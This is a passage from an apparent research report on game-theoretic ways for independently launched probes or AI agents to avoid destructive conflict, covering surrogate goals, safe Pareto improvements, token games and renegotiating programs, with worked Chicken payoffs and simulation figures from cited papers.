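Wasting one's own energy is a more promising candidate, because every seed that can fight needs energy. *Implementing surrogate goals* uses a corresponding goal of preventing people from burning their own money. But a fixed exchange rate between wasted energy and concessions would not work. If the seed treated every 0.9 units of waste as a loss of 10, a counterpart too weak to do it much harm could extort it by burning fuel. Concession equivalence requires the seed to estimate what ordinary threat this particular counterpart could have made, how credible it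 would have been and what resources it would have taken. A flexible seed can try to do that at contact, but a frozen one needs a rule that already covers counterparts its builder never imagined.

The seed's copies and allies further complicate the choice of a surrogate goal. Baumann imagines that Alice's relatives also want her to live, and each adopts a different surrogate goal. Threatening Alice's sphere then pressures only Alice, while threatening her life pressures the whole family, so Bob may prefer to threaten her life. Copies of one seed can avoid this by sharing a surrogate goal. Allied builders would have to agree on one before launch, but those whose goals only partly overlap might not want to, since each could then lose resources to threats meant for another. Baumann proposes a mapping that gives similar real goals similar surrogates, but he doesn't know how agents that can't communicate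 would settle on the same mapping.

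## What is a safe Pareto improvement, and when does one exist?

A surrogate goal protects a builder against threats, but two seeds can also fight because each wants the same 60% of a system. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) develops a formal theory of safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) that can cover such fights. In this theory, an SPI replaces the game the parties would have played with another whose outcome is certain to be at least as good for every party. A surrogate goal is one kind of SPI, provided threateners treat it as they would have treated the real goal.

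### Two commissions and a desert

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's example, geologists find oil in a desert between Aliceland and Bobbesia, and both countries want to annex it. Each parliament appoints a commission to decide what to do, because it trusts the commission's judgement more than its own. By default, each parliament tells its commission to do the best it can for the country, and can't predict what the commission will choose. A builder whose seed will bargain on the builder's behalf is in a similar position, though Oesterheld and Conitzer don't discuss probes.

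Each commission decides whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Oesterheld and Conitzer's 2021 manuscript gives the payoffs of this Demand Game, with Aliceland's first:

| | Demand, army | Refrain, army | Demand, no army | Refrain, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Demand, army** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Refrain, army** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| **Demand, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
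| **Refrain, no army** | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Raising an army is better whatever the other country does, since an armed country can invade an unarmed one. Both therefore arm, which leaves the four cells at the top left, a game of Chicken in which each side loses 3 if there is a war.

Both parliaments would like to rule out war but, as in the earlier game of Chicken, each may refuse a compromise because it expects to win. Oesterheld and Conitzer also suppose that the parliaments can't, or won't, assign probabilities to what their commissions will do, and therefore look for a change that leaves both countries at least as well off in every case.

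Each parliament forbids its commission to raise an army. It also tells the commission to treat a clash of unarmed demands as if it were a war, worth −3, although the clash is really worth 1 to each country. The commissions now face this game:

| | Demand | Refrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Demand** | −3, −3 | 2, 0 |
| **Refrain** | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The numbers match those of the armed game, so the commissions should demand or refrain as they would have in that game. If they would have gone to war, they now end in a diplomatic clash, and each country gets 1 instead of −3. Every other outcome is worth the same as before.

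Suppose both commissions play the mixed equilibrium, in which each demands with probability 1/4. By default, war would break out one time in 16 and each country's average payoff would be 0.75. Under the new instructions, each country's average payoff would be 1.

Each parliament must make its instruction conditional on the other's, or Bobbesia could raise an army against a neighbour that had promised not to have one. Oesterheld and Conitzer model each instruction as a program that can read the other. A program might play the new game if the other program is identical to it, and otherwise demand the desert with an army. They prove that every SPI can be reached this way, with neither side gaining by switching programs, as long as the default gives each player at least the payoff its opponents could hold it down to.

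### What the guarantee rests on

One of the argument's two assumptions about how delegates play is that they never choose a strictly dominated action, and that deleting such an action doesn't change what they do. This assumption reduces the Demand Game to the four cells where both sides are armed.

The other assumption is that delegates play isomorphic games the same way. Two games are isomorphic if their actions can be paired up so that each player's payoff *v* in one game becomes *mv* + *b* in the other, where *m* > 0 and *b* are constants that can differ between players. Such a rescaling, like a switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change the players' best replies or the game's equilibria.

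Oesterheld and Conitzer write Π(*G*) for the outcome the delegates would reach in game *G*, which the original players don't know. An outcome correspondence is a claim that if Π(*G*) is some outcome *a*, then Π(*G*′) lies in a particular set of outcomes Φ(*a*). Their main theorem is that *G*′ is an SPI on *G* exactly when a correspondence holds in which every outcome in Φ(*a*) is at least as good as *a* for every player. The proof is short, but it is hard to know which correspondences hold, and for that the theorem relies on the two assumptions.

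Both assumptions are reasonable for delegates that look only at payoffs, but each could fail for seeds. A seed frozen on "claim 60% of every system and fight for it" doesn't base its behaviour on payoffs, so the second assumption doesn't determine how it would play an altered game. A commission whose new instructions haven't fully taken hold might also make bolder demands when it knows that no army will fight if demands clash. The assumption about dominated actions could fail because a seed committed to punishing refusal may wreck a system even though doing so never improves its payoff. Oesterheld and Conitzer exclude such cases by assuming that delegates can't make further commitments of their own.

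Sometimes one side can create an SPI alone. In another of their examples, two players each send a robot to work on one of two projects. Player 1 prefers Project 1 and Player 2 prefers Project 2, but both do better if the robots choose the same project. Robot 1 gains by stealing from a resource that Robot 2 manages, so by default Robot 1 steals and Robot 2 guards the resource tightly. If both robots choose Project 1, Player 1 gets 4 and Player 2 gets 2, but they would get 5 and 3 without the theft and the guarding.

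Player 1 can commit her robot not to steal, which leaves Robot 2 no reason to guard. But under her real payoffs, honest work on Project 1 is never worse for her than honest work on Project 2, so her robot might now push harder for Project 1, at Player 2's expense. To prevent this, she also tells it to value each honest outcome as it would have valued the matching dishonest one. The choice between projects then has the same structure as before, and each player gets at least 1 more in every outcome.

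A player who alone can commit may still have reason to choose an SPI over the commitment that suits it best. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the other side may retaliate against a commitment that leaves it worse off, as people do in the Ultimatum Game. An SPI avoids giving the other side this reason to retaliate, because it doesn't leave them worse off.

Finding an SPI of this kind can be hard. The players need a part of the game with the same structure as the part their delegates would have played, but with better outcomes. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that deciding whether such an SPI exists is NP-complete, so a proposed answer is quick to check, but no known method of finding one stays fast as games grow. If the players can instead invent new options for their delegates and attach any achievable payoffs to them, the search takes polynomial time, which is manageable even for large games.

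### Choosing between games without predicting them

*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) applies the same reasoning to anyone who decides which game others will play. Suppose you are choosing whether Alice and Bob will play Chicken or a trivial game that pays each of them $5. The right choice depends on which equilibrium of Chicken they would reach, and Oesterheld and Conitzer think that question is probably unsolvable.

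You can sometimes choose between games without predicting how they will be played. Their example has three versions of Chicken. The first includes an extra action that is strictly dominated, and the second is the same game without it, so Alice and Bob should play these two alike. The third has the same structure as the second, but every payoff *x* becomes 2*x* + 4, so they should play these alike too. Whatever happens in the first game, the corresponding outcome in the third is therefore better for both players, so the third is the better choice regardless of who would dare.

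A game with similar structure isn't necessarily a safe Pareto improvement. Replacing each payoff *x* with 2*x* + 4 preserves the game's structure but raises only payoffs above −4. In the Chicken game used earlier for seeds, it would lower the payoff of war from −9 to −14.

The person choosing need not care about both players equally. The same method finds "safe improvements" by the chooser's own standard, whether the aim is to favour one player or to increase the chooser's profit. A builder could use it this way to decide which kind of game its seed should enter.

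With arbitrary assumptions about how games correspond, checking whether one game is a safe improvement on another is co-NP-complete. A single consistent way of playing the games in which the supposed improvement does worse refutes it, but nobody knows a generally fast way to rule out every such case. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that the problem becomes tractable for most natural assumptions, including the two above. Under these assumptions, combining known correspondences a few at a time, as in the three Chickens, finds every correspondence the assumptions imply.

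### Token games

Changing a delegate's payoffs helps only if the other side can verify that the delegate pursues the new ones. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025), in *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, point out that verifying this takes a lot of insight into how the delegate decides, and seems infeasible when the people deciding have their own stake in the result. They propose promises that others can check afterwards from what the parties did.

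In a token game, the parties play a symbolic copy of their conflict. Each writes down an action, and both reveal their choices at the same time. The choices have no direct effect, but the parties have promised in advance what they will really do for each possible result. They can scramble their choices until both have arrived, as in the boomerang protocol, so that neither sees the other's choice early. If a promise involves chance, they can toss a coin jointly by exchanging messages.

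Sauerberg and Oesterheld work through an example in their 2026 paper, using the earlier game of Chicken with the column player's extra action, Concede, put back in:

| | Dare | Swerve | Concede |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dare** | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| **Swerve** | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

The column player never concedes by default, but conceding produces a combined payoff of 8, and no other outcome produces more than 6. For two seeds, Concede might mean that one leaves the system entirely, which spares the other the cost of defending it. If the row player can share the gain, both can come out ahead. The parties agree to play a token version of Dare and Swerve and to act on the result as follows:

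| Token result | What the parties then do | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | Both dare with probability 5/12, both swerve with probability 7/12 | −2, −2 |
| Row dares, column swerves | Column concedes, row pays it 3 | 5, 3 |
| Row swerves, column dares | Column concedes, row pays it 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | Column concedes, row pays it 4 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff *v* has become 0.5*v* + 2.5, so −9 turns into −2, 1 into 3, and 3 into 4, while 5 stays the same. The token game has the same structure as the original without Concede, so the parties should play it the same way, and no result is worse for either of them.

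In the mixed equilibrium of the token game, each side dares with probability 1/6, as in the original game. If the opponent dares with probability *p*, the average payoff is 5 − 7*p* for daring and 4 − *p* for swerving, and these are equal at *p* = 1/6. Each side's average payoff rises from 2.67 to 3.83, and the chance of a real war falls from one in 36 to about one in 86.

The parties would still sometimes fight after a token crash because promising to settle for 4 each instead would remove the reason to swerve. Daring would pay 4 against a darer, where swerving pays 3, and 5 against a swerver, where swerving pays 4. Both would therefore always dare and get 4 each. A party that would otherwise have dared alone and won 5 would lose by this, so it would refuse to sign. The crash has to stay bad enough to keep each side as cautious as it was.

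Randomization can sometimes replace payments. In Sauerberg and Oesterheld's Seaway Dispute, two countries contest a strait that melting ice has opened. Each can claim the disputed middle or the whole strait, and can send its navy or only make an announcement. Claiming the whole strait is dominated, because a country that does so alone faces international outrage. By default, the countries therefore play Chicken over the middle, and a country that wins it unopposed gets 5 while the other gets 0.

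Suppose instead that both claim the whole strait and only one sends its navy. That country gets 8 and the other −1, which is 7 in total. If the token winner gets this prize with probability 2/3 and the token loser gets it otherwise, they average 5 and 2. The loser is better off and the winner is no worse off. The same rule, 0.6*v* + 2, lifts a war from −10 to −4, which the parties can produce with an even chance of war or joint control. (The paper's table prints −5.5 for this cell, which doesn't fit the rule.)

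### Why ordinary Chicken has no such improvement

Without Concede, the Chicken payoffs allow no token game that improves on them, even if the players can pay each other. If only one player dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3. All three peaceful outcomes total 6, the most possible in the game. Raising one player's payoff in any of them would lower the other's, so an SPI has to leave all three unchanged.

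The same rule must apply to all of a player's payoffs, turning each payoff *v* into *mv* + *b*. If the rule leaves 5 and 1 unchanged, then 5*m* + *b* = 5 and *m* + *b* = 1, so *m* = 1 and *b* = 0. The payoff from war therefore stays at −9.

A small asymmetry in payoffs can be enough for a safe Pareto improvement to exist. If the row player gets 6 instead of 5 for daring alone, that outcome totals 7, more than any other, which leaves room to improve the others. Sauerberg and Oesterheld replace each of the row player's payoffs *v* with 0.8*v* + 1.2 and leave the column player's payoffs unchanged. The row player's payoff rises from −9 to −6 in war, from 1 to 2 when it swerves alone, and from 3 to 3.6 when both swerve. Payments between the players make this possible, but the column player gains nothing.

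Under their general condition for payments, an SPI exists if the delegates would never reach the game's highest total payoff by default. If they might reach it, an SPI requires that some player get the same payoff in every default outcome with that total. This payoff must be the player's best or worst, and the player must have at least one other possible payoff.

So no symmetric version of Chicken has an SPI with payments unless some dominated action leads to a higher total payoff. If the two one-sided outcomes have the highest total, each player gets its best payoff in one of them and a worse payoff in the other. If mutual swerving has the highest total, each player's payoff there lies between its best and its worst. Two equally strong seeds that want the same system in the same way could easily be in a symmetric game, so this case matters in practice.

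### Burning value and selling the risk

The parties might also promise to destroy some of their own wealth after certain token results. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found, to their surprise, that this allows some SPIs that would not otherwise exist. In one of their examples, the players can reach (6, 2), where neither can gain without the other losing, and the game's structure means that any SPI must leave the second player's payoffs unchanged. Another outcome pays (4, 0). The only available ways to give the first player more than 4 there also give the second player more than 0, which an SPI can't do in this game. So they play a (5, 5) outcome instead, and the second player destroys its 5, leaving (5, 0).

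In two-player games, burning makes an SPI possible in two cases. In the first, every default outcome could be improved for one player without hurting the other. In the second, exactly one default payoff pair can't be improved in this way, and it gives a player its best default payoff while that player has at least one other possible payoff. Ordinary Chicken fits neither case because three of its default payoff pairs can't be improved in this way. When an SPI exists only because of burning, only one player can gain.

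Burning wealth is also useful in Chicken with Concede. After a token crash, both parties could swerve, getting 3 each, and each destroy wealth worth 5. Both would still end up at −2, but without any risk of a real war.

A promise to an outsider can work even in ordinary Chicken. The players create a contract that pays its holder 24 if both dare in the token game and nothing otherwise. The 24 is the difference between the players' best total payoff, 6, and their total if both really dare, −18. If both dare in the token game, they really swerve, get 3 each and pay the holder 12 each, which leaves both at −9. Their payoffs are the same as in the original game, so they have the same reasons for caution, but nobody fights.

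The players gain by selling the contract. A buyer who expects the mixed equilibrium thinks the contract will pay out one time in 36, and so values it at 2/3. If the players sell it at that price and split the proceeds, each player's average rises from 2.67 to 3, the most that both can average in this game.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld add three conditions to keep the sale from changing how the players behave. The players must make no other commitments before the sale, since otherwise they could raise the price by promising to dare. The buyer must have no influence on play. And the players must not learn the price until they have played, because it would reveal what the buyer expects them to do. The buyer is making a bet, with no guarantee of gaining. With a willing buyer, this method fails only if every default outcome has the same total payoff and no other outcome in the game has a higher one.

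If nobody will buy the contract, two groups of players in separate conflicts can swap contracts. Each group then gains whenever the other group's game goes badly.

### How often these improvements exist

To see how common SPIs are, Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9, drawing each payoff independently from between 0 and 1. They recorded how often each method found an SPI, and repeated the count under the stronger assumption that delegates avoid any action that does worse than some random mixture of others.

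| What the players can commit to | Games with an SPI | Under the stronger assumption |
|---|---|---|
| One agreed deal | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| One agreed deal with payments | 10.1% | 13.8% |
| Altered payoffs for delegates | 6.4% | 8.5% |
| Altered payoffs with payments | 12.1% | 18.1% |
| Token game | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| Token game with burning | 10.6% | 16.4% |
| Token game with payments | 46.3% | 51.6% |

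In the simplest kind of SPI, "one agreed deal", the players commit to a single outcome that is at least as good for both as anything they might have reached by default. For example, they could agree to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Most of the advantage of token games with payments comes from SPIs that help only one player, which exist in 33.0% of all games. Both players can gain in only about 13%, compared with about 8% for token games without payments. The player who doesn't gain from a one-sided SPI loses nothing, but has little reason to go to any trouble for it.

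The frequencies hardly depend on whether the payoffs are uniformly or normally distributed. But independent random payoffs are a poor model of two seeds at one star, whose interests are probably systematically opposed and may be nearly symmetric. Random payoffs also almost never produce the ties that rule out SPIs in ordinary Chicken. The 46% figure is therefore good evidence that payments make token games much more useful, but weak evidence of how often two seeds would have an SPI.

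### What two isolated seeds could use

Nobody has studied these methods for probes, so the rest is inference. It assumes that the two builders never communicated and that the seeds can exchange messages at contact.

To make payments, the seeds need something transferable that both value. Matter, energy and territory are candidates, and a settled seed has plenty of all three. The theory also assumes that players can transfer value without loss or limit, but a newly landed seed may have almost nothing to give. Even rich seeds gain nothing from payments if their conflict is ordinary symmetric Chicken. They would need an outcome with a higher total payoff than any they would otherwise reach, such as one seed leaving the system to the other in exchange for a fleet of new probes.

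Burning is easier to arrange because a seed can visibly waste its own energy without cooperation. But when an SPI depends on burning, only one side benefits.

Betting with outsiders requires a third party that can pay before the token game and collect afterwards, and one is unlikely to be within reach of a contested star. Swapping contracts between meetings looks more practical, since the same two lineages may meet at a thousand stars. But a swap works only if the players don't value what they give away once others have it. If a seed cares about its copies, it loses little by paying seeds of its own lineage elsewhere, so the token crash no longer deters it.

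Every token game also depends on the parties keeping their promises. Sauerberg and Oesterheld expect courts or reputation to ensure this, but two seeds far from home may have neither. In Chicken with Concede, a row player that has received a whole system would do better to keep it and not pay. Seeing the broken promise afterwards doesn't help the other seed if it has already left. Each seed would have to show in advance that its code will honour the result, so the seeds would again need to be transparent to each other.

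Altered payoffs need the same transparency, and the simplest version works only between identical programs, which two strangers would never write by chance. The one-sided version requires less, because a single builder can give its seed altered payoffs before launch. But the builder benefits only if the counterpart can verify those payoffs at contact and change its behaviour in response.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld describe another kind of SPI, in which both parties prove what they would have done by default and promise to replace any wasteful result with a better one. They show that such an SPI exists whenever a possible default outcome could be improved for one party without making it worse for another, as with the crash in ordinary Chicken. They consider proof of a default a strong requirement, since people can rarely show what they would have done. A frozen seed can meet it more easily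 because its default is already written in its code, which a counterpart can check if it can read and trust that code.

Two seeds frozen on Dare could then each carry a clause to share the system with any counterpart that has the same clause and whose default would collide with its own. Each would get 3 instead of −9. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) builds a similar renegotiation into programs that read each other's code. The clause is safe only if it hasn't made the builders more willing to launch seeds that play Dare.

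## Why would the other side take part?

Two seeds frozen on Dare would both gain from a clause telling them to share the system instead of fighting. A builder might still leave the clause out, because including it could change how counterparts bargain, even those that would never have fought its seed. Every SPI faces this problem. No party is worse off if all of them adopt it, but each decides for itself whether to do so.

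In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that, under certain assumptions, a party never does worse by taking part. Their result is about programs in general, so applying it to seeds is again an inference.

### Programs that read each other

In a program game, each player submits a program without seeing the other's. Each program then receives the other's code as input and returns an action. If the programs are *p*₁ and *p*₂, player 1 plays *p*₁(*p*₂) and player 2 plays *p*₂(*p*₁), and the payoffs are those of the ordinary game. The theory assumes that every program eventually stops, although two programs that each try to simulate the other might not.

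Players can use programs like these to make promises that would otherwise be hard to trust. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, and otherwise defect". Two copies of this program cooperate, and nobody can exploit it.

Reading code does not prevent every clash, though. In the paper's Scheduling Game, two people let AI assistants agree on a time for a meeting. Each person gets a payoff of 3 from meeting at their own favourite time and 1 from meeting at the other's. A third time slot gives each of them 1, and both get 0 if the assistants pick different times. Suppose each person thinks the other has probably submitted a program that insists on its owner's favourite time but gives way to a program that never yields. Each person's best reply is then a program that never yields, so both submit one and the meeting never happens.

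This outcome is a subjective equilibrium, meaning each player's program is the best choice given that player's beliefs, which may be wrong. Builders who have never heard of each other are in much the same position.

### A program that renegotiates

A renegotiation program adds some steps to an ordinary program, which DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé call its default. It works like this:

1. Check whether the counterpart is also a renegotiation program. If it isn't, run the default against it.
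2. If it is, work out what would happen if the two defaults played each other.
3. Look up which outcome each program proposes instead. A proposal must be at least as good for both sides as the default outcome.
4. If the two proposals match, carry them out. If they differ, do what the defaults would have done.

DiGiovanni applies this to two AIs that bargain over a successor's values. One demands 50% no matter what, and the other demands 80% and threatens to use a doomsday device. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands, which still clash. But each program also proposes that, if the other side refuses, both should try to take over without the doomsday device. The proposals match, so the AIs fight an ordinary conflict. He mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

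Neither AI has lowered its demand, and each fights only in cases where it would otherwise have faced something worse. The improvement is modest because the two sides had to agree only on leaving out the doomsday device, not on a fair split.

Renegotiation also works in ordinary Chicken, where no token game or change to the delegates' payoffs can help. Those methods had to keep a crash bad for the delegates so that they would stay cautious. In a renegotiation program, the default responds to the original game, and the renegotiation clause only changes what happens afterwards. Two programs whose defaults both dare can therefore still end up sharing.

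### Three reasons to refuse

A builder might worry that a counterpart that takes part will bargain harder because it has less to fear. If every crash in Chicken ended with 3 each, every builder would launch Dare, just as both players would always dare in a token game that made the crash too mild. A builder that would have been the only one to dare, and got 5, would then get 3, so it would rather not take part.

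The counterpart might demand more because you take part. DiGiovanni compares this danger to moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take more risks. The usual remedy is to take part only if the counterpart satisfies participation independence, meaning that it makes the same demand it would have made if you had refused. Your bargaining position is then no worse than if you had stayed out.

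Participation independence does not protect a builder from counterparts that refuse the SPI and bargain harder against anyone who accepts it. A counterpart might treat a renegotiation clause as a sign of weakness and demand 80% from seeds that carry one but 50% from others. The 2024 paper deals with this by assuming players are certain that, when two programs don't renegotiate with each other, each responds to the other as it would have responded to the other's default.

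Under this assumption, a player never loses by adding a renegotiation clause to its program, and sometimes gains. If the counterpart's program has no such clause, both programs behave as they would have without it. If the counterpart has a clause but proposes a different outcome, both sides fall back on their defaults, and again nothing changes. If the proposals match, the player does at least as well as before. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé also assume that players who expect to do equally well with or without the clause will include it.

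The parties may also insist on different improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2024 summary, *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, gives the example of two countries about to fight over territory. One will accept a lottery instead only if the odds match its chance of winning the war, while the other insists on equal odds. Both might prefer either lottery to war, but if neither gives way they fight. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem, and it looks a lot like the bargaining problem that SPIs were meant to make less dangerous.

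### Offering a set of outcomes

The 2024 paper lets each program name a set of acceptable outcomes instead of just one. If the two sets overlap, a shared rule called a selection function picks an outcome from the overlap that neither side can improve on without hurting the other. If the sets don't overlap, the defaults stand.

Suppose that two seeds each demand 60% of a system, that conflict is worth 0 to both, and that neither can use more than 60%. The efficient splits, where neither side can gain without the other losing, run from 60/40 to 40/60. Seed A would like its program's set to contain only 60/40, and seed B would like its own to contain only 40/60. If both do this, the sets don't overlap and the seeds fight.

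Now suppose A also accepts any outcome in which B gets exactly 40% and A gets at least 40%, and B does the same with the roles reversed. The sets now overlap at one point, where each seed gets 40% and the remaining 20% goes unused. A still has a chance of getting 60%. If B is willing to accept 60/40, that split is in both sets, and the selection function should choose it over 40% each because it is better for A and no worse for B.

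DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé call the outcomes that A adds its Pareto meet projection. A should not also add an even split. B might have accepted 60/40, but if it knows that A will take 50/50, it has a reason to remove 60/40 from its set and hold out for 50/50, which would lose A 10 points. Offering B 40% gives B no such reason, because B could have got 40% by giving way completely.

The set also has to depend on the counterpart's program. Suppose A's and B's sets overlap at an outcome that gives A 55% and B 30%. If A always added an outcome of 40% each to its set, and B accepted that too, the selection function might pick it, and A would lose 15 percentage points. A should add outcomes that improve on the one it would otherwise have reached, by giving B 40% and itself at least 55%. To do this, it has to know what B's program would have accepted.

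The players have no reason to disagree over which selection function to use. If one function tends to favour B, A can name a narrower set to reach the same outcome as under another function. But both players do need to use the same function, just as they need to write their programs in a language both can read.

### What the theorem guarantees

The paper's main theorem shows that if a subjective equilibrium leaves some player below a certain minimum, there is another subjective equilibrium, with the same beliefs, in which every player has added its projection to its program and nobody ends up below that minimum. The players don't have to agree on this beforehand, since each weakly prefers to add its own projection.

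The minimum is the Pareto meet minimum, the lowest payoff a player gets in any efficient outcome. DiGiovanni sums up the result as leaving no agent worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. If both sides demand 60%, this suggests each gets at least 40%. But the formal minimum depends on the most lopsided efficient split possible, even if nobody demanded it, so it is 40% only if no efficient split is more lopsided than 60/40.

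| Most of the system that either side can use | Most lopsided efficient splits | Guaranteed to each side |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60/40 and 40/60 | 40% |
| 80% | 80/20 and 20/80 | 20% |
| All of it | 100/0 and 0/100 | 0% |

If two seeds could each use the whole system, the theorem guarantees each no more than the payoff of getting none of it. If conflict is also worth 0, as in the earlier table of two successors, the theorem does not protect them.

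A builder could instead tie the fallback to the actual demands, so that each side gets whatever the other's demand leaves over. In the 60–60 clash, this gives each side 40%, regardless of how much each can use. But if one side demands 80% and the other 50%, the greedier side falls back to 50% and the other to 20%. Demanding 80% doesn't reduce the greedier side's own fallback, so the fallback gives it no reason to ask for less. The theorem doesn't cover such a rule.

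The guarantee matters most when conflict is worse than total surrender. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of mutually assured destruction. If both parties would rather yield to any demand than be annihilated, the theorem's strategies avoid annihilation. By the same logic, the theorem helps little when seeds would lose only the contested system by fighting, but much more when their war could spread to everything their lineages own.

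In the Chicken game this report uses for the seeds, the lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is 1, so the theorem replaces the war payoff of −9 with at least 1 each. The seeds can get 1 each by sharing the system, which gives them 3 each, and then each destroying something worth 2. They could also draw lots, with a one-in-six chance of war and sharing otherwise. This would also average 1 each, but some real wars would still happen.

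Two programs that have reached the minimum may not eliminate the remaining waste by renegotiating further. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé prove that for any fixed number of rounds, there are beliefs under which the players hardly improve on the minimum. Suppose each player thinks the other will probably accept almost any terms in the last round. Each then offers only slightly more in every round to avoid giving away too much. Payoffs rise every round, but the total gain is very small.

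### Which assumptions would isolated seeds meet?

The proof assumes simultaneous commitment, meaning that each player chooses its program independently of the other. Two builders who launch before any signal could pass between them satisfy this assumption better than almost anyone on Earth, provided that both seeds are frozen. The assumption fails if a flexible seed reads its counterpart's code before choosing a program, or if one builder broadcasts its policy ahead of its seeds to influence others. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the core argument doesn't depend on simultaneity, but says that this needs to be checked more precisely.

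According to the Center on Long-Term Risk summary, simultaneity in this sense also requires each party either to believe that its choice is negligible evidence about what others choose, or to ignore such evidence. Lack of contact between builders is not enough, because they may still reason alike. The proof does not cover a builder that takes its own decision to launch Dare as evidence that others did the same.

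The proof's assumptions about refusers are harder to assess because they concern what the builder believes. DiGiovanni defends them roughly as follows. Suppose A offers B a fallback only if B doesn't bargain harder against parties that accept SPIs. B would then lose the fallback by bargaining harder, so A shouldn't expect B to do so.

This argument assumes that B responds to the details of A's program. But an agent that fears being exploited through those details might look only at something coarse, such as whether its counterpart uses SPIs at all, and demand more from counterparts that do. This worry is stronger for builders who cannot observe each other, because they can only guess coarsely about other builders.

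The other problem is that the 2024 program doesn't make its fallback conditional in this way, but offers the projection to any program of the right type, however aggressive. In the 60–60 example, without A's fallback, a B that insists on 60% risks getting 0. With the fallback, it risks only dropping to 40%, the share it would get by giving way. B then loses nothing by insisting, and A loses the 60% it would have won if B had given way. The researcher Lukas Finnveden pointed this out, and *Update for readers*, a note added to the forum version of the summary, accepts that the argument is "pretty questionable" as the paper defines the projection. The proposed repair is for A to add its projection only if B doesn't punish it for doing so. The note calls this promising but doesn't express much confidence in it.

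The theorem follows from its assumptions, but Finnveden's objection is a reason to doubt that players would hold the beliefs the theorem assumes, at least until somebody finishes the repair.

The proof also requires each side to verify what the other's program would have done against a different counterpart. If A can't check this, it can't tell whether B's default has always demanded 60% or demands it only from seeds with a clause. Launching in ignorance makes no difference here, because the checking happens at contact. As with other proofs of a default, a frozen seed can meet this requirement more easily than a flexible one.

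The paper leaves to future work a further difficulty for seeds from different origins. Step 1 of the renegotiation program checks whether the counterpart is a program of the same type, usually by seeing whether its code follows a known template. Two builders who never communicated would share no template, programming language or selection function. They have no conflict of interest over these things, so two seeds that can talk might settle them at contact. For instance, a builder could give its seed a version of its program for each selection function and have the seed accept whichever function the counterpart proposes. The builder would have to plan for this before launch.

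Finally, the paper assumes complete information, so both sides know what every outcome is worth to each of them. The paper suggests that the result could be extended to private information by using commitments that reveal it only under certain conditions. Two sides from different stars would need this extension, since neither could easily tell what a star system is worth to the other.

### When the demand anticipates the clause

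Participation independence means that a seed makes the same demand as it would have made if the counterpart had refused. This condition doesn't cover the builder's reasons for choosing that demand. DiGiovanni therefore also discusses foreknowledge independence, which means that the demand is the same as it would have been if the agent had known, before setting it, that the counterpart would refuse.

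In his example, an agent demands 60% of a pie whether or not its counterpart takes part, so it satisfies participation independence. But it violates foreknowledge independence, because it would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the counterpart would refuse. It demands 60% because it expects the SPI to soften most conflicts.

A builder in the Chicken game can easily end up doing this. Suppose a share *w* of counterparts carry a clause that turns a crash into 1 each, and that a share *p* of all counterparts dare, whether or not they have the clause. A builder whose own seed has the clause does better with Dare than with Swerve when

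*p* < 1/(6 − 5*w*).

The limit is the familiar 1/6 if no counterpart has the clause, about 29% if half of them have it, and about 67% if nine in ten do.

Now suppose that half of counterparts have the clause and 20% dare. The builder launches a seed that dares against everyone. A counterpart that read the seed's code would find that the seed makes the same demand whether or not the counterpart takes part. But if the builder had known that its seed would meet only refusers, it would have chosen Swerve, because 20% is more than 1/6. Its seed goes to war with one refuser in five, when it would otherwise have fought none.

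If every builder has the clause and knows that the others do, Dare is better for any *p* below 1, so they all launch it and each gets 1 in every meeting. Nobody fights, but each would have averaged about 2.67 in the mixed equilibrium without the clause. The clause is still an improvement for any two seeds that were going to crash anyway, but it leaves the builders worse off because it changes which seeds they launch. If a crash led to sharing for 3 each, the builders would avoid this loss, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that much.

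Which kind of independence the other parties would insist on is an open question. Participation independence is simple to justify, and in the 2024 setting it is enough when combined with the assumptions about beliefs. DiGiovanni says the case for foreknowledge independence is less clear, although some researchers consider it important. Its main attraction is that adopting the SPI can't make conflict more likely with parties who refuse it.

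By reading the seed's code, a counterpart can check participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. Participation independence concerns how the program responds to different counterparts. Foreknowledge independence depends on what the builder would have launched if it had believed something else, and the program needn't contain any trace of that. A stranger at a distant star would have to infer foreknowledge independence from whatever it can learn about the builder.

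### A gap in the justification

Oesterheld and Conitzer show that, however the delegates play, an SPI is at least as good as one particular default, in which the delegates play the true game. They don't show that it is at least as good as every other instruction the players could have given. Oesterheld has pointed out this gap in the argument for SPIs, and DiGiovanni restates it.

In the story of the two countries and the desert, the SPI never leaves Aliceland worse off than the default. But Aliceland's parliament could tell its commission to demand the desert, with an army, whatever happens. If Bobbesia's commission would see this and back down, Aliceland gets a payoff of 2. In that case, being better than the default is no reason for Aliceland to choose the SPI, because Aliceland wouldn't have used the default.

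One way to close the gap is to stop treating any strategy as the default. The 2024 paper does this by comparing whatever program a player would like to submit, including one that always demands the desert, with the same program plus a renegotiation clause. Aliceland can therefore submit a stubborn program and still include the clause. The argument then relies more on the assumptions about beliefs, since a player might worry that the clause makes its stubbornness less effective.

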